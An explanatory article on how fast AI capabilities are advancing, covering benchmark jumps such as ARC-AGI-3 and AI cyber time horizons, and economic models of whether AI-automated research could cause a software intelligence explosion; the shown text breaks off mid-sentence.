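| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
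| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The largest step was the 6.6 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. OpenAI's o1 models were the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the record had been rising by about 8 points a year until April 2024, and o1-mini came out 12 weeks (0.23 years) after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI Impacts' method for historical technologies then gives:

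years of progress = 6.6 / 8 = 0.83

size of jump = 0.83 − 0.23 = 0.60 years

That is about seven months, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. The uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone means the jump could be anywhere from two to nine months. The choice of trend matters more. The record rose by only 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate the jump equals two years of progress. GPT-3.5 may have made a larger jump in 2022, but Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

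The change in the rate of progress had a larger effect than the jump. Epoch AI found that the record score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about 15 points a year. A change of slope isn't a discontinuity, because no single model has to score far above the trend, but it can still make a forecast badly wrong. Extending the old trend from GPT-4 Turbo would have given a score of 162.5 in August 2028, and Claude Fable 5 reached it more than two years earlier.

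Epoch's 2026 report describes the same period slightly differently. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, one line for older models and another for reasoning models worked best. The second line starts higher, which Epoch calls "a one-off jump", and is two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data how much of the change was a jump and how much was faster growth.

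The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check the answers, so Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

The scale itself is another reason for caution. The forum post *General capability* points out that the intervals on the ECI, like those on IQ scales, depend on the statistical model. Going from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 150 to 160, so a different scale could make the same progress look smoother or more abrupt.

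### Sudden rises on single tests

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more for using fewer moves. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above about 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, according to Noqta, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 with 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September.

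The total gain in that series stands out more than any single step. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success rose three- to sixfold with each of these models. There was also no earlier trend to jump ahead of, because the test was new and its designers had chosen tasks that AI was bad at.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and controls what it remembers. All the figures above come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is meant to treat every company's models alike. It isn't clear from ARC Prize's testing policy whether the harness stayed exactly the same from March to September. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticises this harness for deleting the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest part of the record when it grew too long.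 When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol got on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large gain in two months. But some of the ability probably existed before the official scores showed it.

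ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", but broader measures don't show one. On the ECI, Astra scored 4.5 points above the record set 12 weeks earlier, which put it about one month ahead of the recent trend of 14 points a year. TNW reports that Astra initially scored no higher than its predecessor on another broad index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows a similar contrast. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. Epoch had corrected the test in June 2026, after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections could have raised scores, because a model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, but they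 can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%.

Under Epoch's formula, steady progress could cause a jump in a benchmark score. If all the problems are about equally hard and the slope, a, is 1, a model three units below their difficulty solves 5% of them and a model three units above it solves 95%. Over those 14 months, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 17 points a year, only slightly faster than its trend.

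The strongest candidate for a real jump is in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time of these horizons at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

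Better tools can't easily explain that result, because AISI gives every model the same simple software and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The size of the jump is hard to measure because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Its limit could be far higher than the test shows. If it could handle tasks eight times as long as the trend predicted, it would be three doublings, or 14 months, ahead. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

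A later version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one of which no model had completed before. This shows that an update to an existing model can bring a notable gain, which someone tracking only new releases would miss. The simulated networks were small and undefended, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do against a real company.

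### Jumps in the world that the index misses

A smooth index can hide a jump like this because cybersecurity is a small part of what it measures. If one ability out of forty improves enormously and the rest improve as usual, the index hardly moves, though the effect on the world may be much larger. Luke Emberson finds in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview's release in April.

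Some of that rise may be temporary. The software already contained years of undiscovered flaws, and disclosures could fall once people have fixed the easiest ones to find. The organisations may also have been searching harder because they feared attackers would soon have similar models. Even so, a measure of real events more than tripled within months while the ECI stayed close to its trend.

AI's rapid progress on tests has had a gradual effect in most businesses. The share of firms reporting AI use on a US Census question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). At that pace it would take more than eleven years to reach 90%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40%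 of which were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

These figures understate the growth in use, because a firm counts once whether it has one employee asking a chatbot for help or thousands of agents writing software. But they are still good evidence that better AI doesn't change most firms quickly. Each firm has to reorganise its own work, whereas a small team with one capable model can search for flaws in software that millions of people use. A jump in ability is therefore more likely to have sudden effects in hacking than in banking or health care, at least while people still decide where to use AI.

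## When AI research done by AI would speed itself up

AI research is another field in which a small team with a capable model could have sudden effects, because a developer can use each new model to help build the next one. If this loop kept accelerating without extra hardware or human researchers, it would be a software intelligence explosion, where "software" includes algorithms, code and training data. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

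Researchers now express Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in equations, which reduce much of it to one number they can try to measure.

### The standard model

The equations come from the economist Charles Jones, who published them in 1995 to explain how technology improves across a whole economy. For AI, they relate software quality, A, to research effort, E. If a model built in 2025 needs a third of the training compute that a 2024 model needed for the same performance, A has tripled. E is the number of researchers, adjusted for how productive they are. The amount by which A rises in a short time is:

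dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster research goes with more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time software quality doubles.

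Suppose both exponents are 1, and a company that starts the year with 1,000 human researchers doubles its software quality by the end of the year. To keep doubling it every year, the company needs 2,000 researchers at the start of the second year and 4,000 at the start of the third. Economists have found a similar pattern in computer chips, farming and drug development, where it has taken more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

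Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If better software makes the AI twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort grows in proportion to software quality. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and every improvement in software raises the growth rate. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, every improvement lowers the growth rate, and if r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

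The ratio r is also the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If the growth rate is constant, E^λ and A^β must rise by the same factor. When E doubles, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A must double λ/β times to raise A^β by the same factor. If r is 2, doubling research effort therefore doubles software quality twice, which provides four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, software quality rises by only half a doubling, which provides about 1.4 times as many.

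An explosion requires each round of improvement to enable a larger one. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before that happens.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work through an example with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 1/1.31, or 76%, as long as the one before.

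For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency:

time for nine doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

If r is below 1, each doubling instead takes longer than the last. The table compares their example with one in which β is still 1.01 but λ is 0.80, so r is 0.79 and each doubling takes 16% longer than the one before.

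| Doubling of software quality | Length if r = 1.39 | Total time | Length if r = 0.79 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 11 months | 6.0 months | 16 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14 months | 8.1 months | 31 months |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 16 months | 10.8 months | 51 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17 months | 14.4 months | 78 months |

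After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good in either case. With the lower r, reaching that point takes six and a half years, and by then progress is about a quarter as fast as at the start.

The example's λ of 1.40 is a problem because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers who work in parallel duplicate some effort. The exponents are averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate each exponent separately, but hope that their ratio is more reliable.

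That defence helps settle whether progress accelerates, which depends on the ratio of λ to β, but not how fast, which depends on the difference between them. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take 23 months instead of 17. With smaller exponents in the same ratio, it would take even longer.

The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that many tokens as a day's work for a human researcher. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers.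 Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands of people.

Taken literally, the equation implies that if λ is 1.40, going from 2,000 researchers to 2 million would speed up progress 16,000-fold, and software quality would then double in about twelve minutes. The 17-month example avoids this absurd result by starting at today's pace, so it leaves out any speed-up at the moment AI takes over the research.

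### Estimating r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software quality in three fields. It uses the number of published papers as a measure of effort, since more productive researchers tend to publish more. For software quality, it uses existing estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given performance had fallen.

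For language models, their central estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 1.07 and 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1.

Papers are a crude measure of the work done inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, which makes total research input grow about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold. Because r compares numbers of doublings, we divide the logarithmic growth rates behind these rounded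 figures, 1.10 for software efficiency and 1.15 for research input:

r = 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.96

The two methods therefore lead to different conclusions about whether progress in language models would accelerate. The lower figure also includes growth in compute, which would stop in a purely software-driven explosion, so the effect of adding researchers alone could be much smaller.

Estimates for other fields are equally mixed. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12) and 1.2 for computer vision (range 0.4 to 3.6). The computer vision estimate comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation by the research group Forethought. The simulation also assumes that AI research labour grows in proportion to software quality.

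Several errors could make the published estimates of r too high. AI companies were rapidly adding compute while their software improved, and some improvements work much better in large models. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Some of the software progress attributed to research effort may therefore be due to growing compute, and r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

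Other errors push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, including better software for using tools. Those based on a single company also miss ideas from outside it. Suppose software quality and a company's research effort both double three times, which gives an r of 1. If effort across the whole field, including universities, doubled only twice in the same period, r would be 1.5. Estimates based on paper counts have a similar problem with ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision. But outside research may deserve less weight than this suggests, because many methods that work in a university's small models may fail in a company's large ones.

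Which way the choice of A biases the result is less clear. Existing estimates measure training efficiency, which lets a company build a more capable AI with the same chips. The model depends on how many researchers that AI is worth, which nobody has measured. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". One brilliant researcher may do what any number of mediocre ones can't, in which case gains in ability would count for more than the model assumes. But if A measured intelligence itself, it may have grown more slowly than training efficiency has, and r would be lower.

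Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead, such as testing how much of the improvement in software comes from better training data. One reader doubts this approach and would rather study which research tasks AI still can't do and how fast it is overcoming the obstacles.

### When some tasks still need people

Tadepalli's approach is close to what that reader suggested. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Some tasks always need people, though their share keeps shrinking.

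AI can then improve in two ways. It becomes more capable when it learns to do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient when each chip gets more work done on tasks the AI can already do. These terms differ slightly from ordinary usage, because doing an existing task better counts as efficiency.

Making AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do can't produce an explosion alone. Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks that can't replace one another, and people do all of them. AI then takes over nine and becomes almost infinitely fast at them. All the human researchers can move to the tenth task, which then goes ten times as fast as before, but research as a whole can't go faster than that. If plentiful work on the other nine can partly make up for a shortage of the tenth, there is still a limit, but it is higher, at about 370 times the original speed for the degree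 of substitution Tadepalli assumes.

Greater capability alone can't make AI research speed itself up either. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 9,000. As AI learns more tasks, the company spreads the same chips over more of the work. However many tasks the company automates, it never has more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labour, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

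An explosion therefore requires two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When A rises by 1%, the work each chip can do rises by η% and the share of tasks that need people falls by μ%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is equivalent to r being above 1. The capability condition is additional, and matters because some tasks still need people.

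Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. As before, the calculation divides the logarithm of growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the logarithm of growth in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold a year). At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustaining an explosion requires it to become at least twice as efficient.

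The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It combines the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023 with data on how long research tasks take. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work.

Tadepalli used 96 tasks that METR had timed people on, but that 60% depends on only the 15 that took longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, as would assuming that tasks can't make up for one another at all. Either change alone would still satisfy the condition, but both together would lower the returns to about 0.5.

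To allow for errors like these, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because a central estimate very near the threshold, with a wide margin of error on both sides, will almost automatically produce an explosion in about half of the simulations. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by just 6% would prevent one.

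Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how quickly AI is getting more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where efficiency grew at rates in the slowest fifth of the range, but in 85% of those where it grew at rates in the fastest fifth.

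Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. Tadepalli's average gives half its weight to the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That measure alone would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. Another of the measures, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would put them at about 0.1. The periods also differ, since the data on running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures begin in late 2022.

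The model leaves out some routes to an explosion. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, for example, the model would treat this only as greater efficiency on that task. It also can't describe what would happen if no tasks needed people, as Chan and colleagues assume. And it leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

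Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run. Even if one of them fails, automating a large share of research could speed up progress for years, as long as the main constraint isn't yet the tasks that still need people or the limited number of AI researchers.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

If r is above 1, the standard model predicts that software quality will become infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the 17-month example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so even an infinite number of doublings would take only 4.5/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months. Researchers take the singularity as a sign that the model must fail some time before that date.

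Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that AI progress could accelerate dramatically without reaching infinity in finite time. With full automation, the standard model makes the rate at which A rises proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Whenever this exponent is above 1, A grows faster than exponentially and also reaches infinity in finite time. The two results occur together because the model assumes a power of A. If the rate were proportional to A × log A instead, A would still grow faster than any exponential but would be finite on every future date.

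This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, because they could share more ideas. Kurzweil had suggested the same formula for that reason. Ord concedes that the formula describes a narrow range of cases, which a little duplicated work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily rule out.

Ord's stronger argument is about generation time, the time needed to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. In the standard model, improvement is continuous, and each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can benefit.

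Suppose each generation takes six months, and its score is the square of the previous generation's. Starting from 10, the score rises to 100, 10,000, 100 million and, after two years, 10 quadrillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the score can't become infinite in any finite period, because only a finite number of generations fit into it and each adds a finite amount. The same holds however much each generation improves, as long as generations take a fixed amount of time.

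Growth can become infinite only if infinitely many generations fit into a limited period, which requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. The table shows three cases that all start with a generation of one year.

| Generations completed | Every generation takes a year | The nth generation takes 1/n of a year | Each generation takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 2.9 years | Just under 2 years |
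| 100 | 100 years | 5.2 years | Just under 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 7.5 years | Just under 2 years |

In the middle case, generation time approaches zero, but so slowly that the total time still grows without limit, and there is no date by which infinitely many generations have finished. In the last case, all of them finish within two years. AI's abilities would then become infinite even if each generation added only one point.

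The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Under these assumptions, speed becomes infinite after four years. But a factory needs some minimum time to make a new generation of chips, however fast the chips' designers think.

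Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each generation takes six months, but successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks. Growth is faster than exponential even though the generation time is constant. Forecasters therefore can't conclude from shrinking doubling times alone that AI's abilities would become infinite in a finite time.

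The table for r = 1.39 also looks less realistic given how long new models take to train. By the fifth doubling in the table, software quality doubles every six weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, developers would have to fit several doublings into each new model, train models much faster or improve existing ones without retraining them from scratch.

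Some loops are much shorter than a training run. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it instructions and tools, then use the new version to rewrite it again. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Loops that offer larger gains take longer, from months for a better training process to decades for a new way of making chips. AI might shorten all of them considerably, but each probably has some minimum length.

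If so, an explosion would have four stages. Progress is roughly exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, each new generation of AI takes less time to develop, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't get any shorter, and if each generation still improves AI by the same percentage, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually AI approaches some limit and progress slows down. Models with r above 1 could therefore describe the second stage well but be wrong about the later ones.

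It would be hard to tell from measurements whether an explosion was under way. In Ord's analysis, whether growth reaches infinity depends on all future levels of software quality, so measurements over a limited range can't settle it unless we assume a particular formula. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall later. Near the threshold, small differences in r lead to completely different outcomes, and Tadepalli's intervals show that researchers are far from measuring r precisely enough to detect those differences.

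As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the choice of scale affects how abrupt progress looks. Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on the kind of task METR tests, its success rate would be 100%, but its time horizon would be infinite. It might still be bad at learning new skills or at other work that METR doesn't test.

Ord doesn't find the absence of a singularity reassuring. Even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

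## What could slow the feedback, and how long a take-off would last

An AI company that automated its research would suddenly have far more researchers, but the same number of chips to test their ideas on. The new researchers might also be bad at some tasks, get in one another's way, wait months for training runs or run short of data. Economists have tried to measure some of these limits, and a few models use them to estimate how long a take-off would last.

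### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, how much faster it could go would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much a company's research effort grows if it starts with one unit each of researchers and chips, which contribute equally, and adds only researchers.

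| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, effort can at most double, because the researchers run out of experiments. If σ is 2, they can make up for the shortage by designing and choosing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, it also requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

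They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with a σ of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. For the price of compute they used GPU rental prices.

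The first specification treats researchers and raw compute as the two inputs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their costs. That implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so AI researchers could largely replace extra compute.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. A trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. If compute halves in price while the largest models become four times as big, each experiment costs twice as much. In the data, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet wages still fell as a share of costs, which suggests that companies couldn't use researchers in place of experiments. The estimate of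 σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments and leaves little variation for prices to explain in the second specification. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The first result also changed when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, with σ falling to 0.89, just below the threshold, although they describe the results as similar.

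The main disagreement is whether small experiments predict how large models will behave. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. If AI got steadily better at predicting large models' behavior from small ones, computing power would limit research less, even if past data showed that it used to be a major constraint.

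A shortage of compute for training could matter too, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. They cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to get larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

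### Hard tasks, crowded teams and slow training

Tadepalli's model showed how tasks that still need people can limit automated research. Cunningham and colleagues add that uneven progress could cause "growth spurts" that soon end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if the process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, software that runs chips at 50% of their full speed can get at most twice as fast.

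In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to help most where there is one number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. But a better score doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers are good at getting many ideas to work together. Lambert was a doctoral student during the excitement about "AutoML", which was supposed to automate the design of AI models, and says it never changed his job.

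Anthropic's own tests suggest that AI may acquire the judgement that research requires. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company compared Claude's decisions about AI research with human researchers' decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The result is self-reported, and choosing well within a project is easier than deciding which project to start. METR's staff, for example, found none of the AI-designed tests in its November update useful.

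Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of AI researchers at once. One person can direct three or four agents, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that n workers can divide among themselves. If p is 95%, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred are 17 times as fast, and a thousand are just under 20 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make the work go more than 20 times as fast.

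One reply is that AI managers could direct the other agents, but Lambert expects the managers to run into the same problem, since copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. A better reply is that AI researchers could improve as well as multiply. Chan and colleagues expect them to get better and faster, and a faster researcher also finishes the undivided 5% of the work sooner.

Training runs are harder to speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop and finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit, much as Ord argues. In the same model, improvements also spread between companies, which is a reason to expect stronger feedback. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to 0.6 units of further progress there and 0.5 at the other. Neither company's progress would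 sustain itself alone, but their combined progress would accelerate, because each unit would lead to 1.1 more.

Researchers disagree about how important data is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, a company with a million AI programmers could still run out of good training data. Filtering training text more carefully probably brings a one-off gain, but AI could help write ever more practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study which argues that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, and that data won't be a bottleneck.

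Data may matter most for how broadly AI improves, since practice tasks are easiest to create where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such "narrow" abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI research could then speed itself up while AI improved much more slowly at most jobs. They add that the narrow system might discover a better way of learning, which would let AI improve quickly at those jobs too.

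### How strong the feedback is now

AI companies have published many signs that AI is speeding up their research. The table lists the main ones, roughly ordered from measures of how much the companies use AI to measures of how much faster they progress. The first two signs come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the OpenAI spending figures come from a chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his blog.

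| Measure | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | From under 5% before early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI (self-reported) |
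| Daily spending on agents by OpenAI's median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic (self-reported; its own models did the rating) |
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff | About 4 times as high with Claude | Anthropic (staff's own estimates) |
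| Productivity of technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI | METR (workers' own estimates) |
| Anthropic's overall pace of progress | Nearly 2 times as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3) | METR (outside assessment) |

The speed-up is mostly smaller on measures that are closer to actual progress. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many good ideas, and $600 a day measures spending rather than results. Anthropic itself has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the lower part of METR's range. Naam is even more sceptical, having found that OpenAI's agents were improving much more slowly on the company's real work than on METR's tasks.

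Even a real doubling of speed might not lead to an explosion. In a paper released in July 2026, with a later version in September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether it would. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much AI models improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with better models. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

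For the first quantity they use 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the second they use 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which means that making algorithms about 17% more efficient adds one point. Since they have almost no data on the third, they calculate how large it would have to be:

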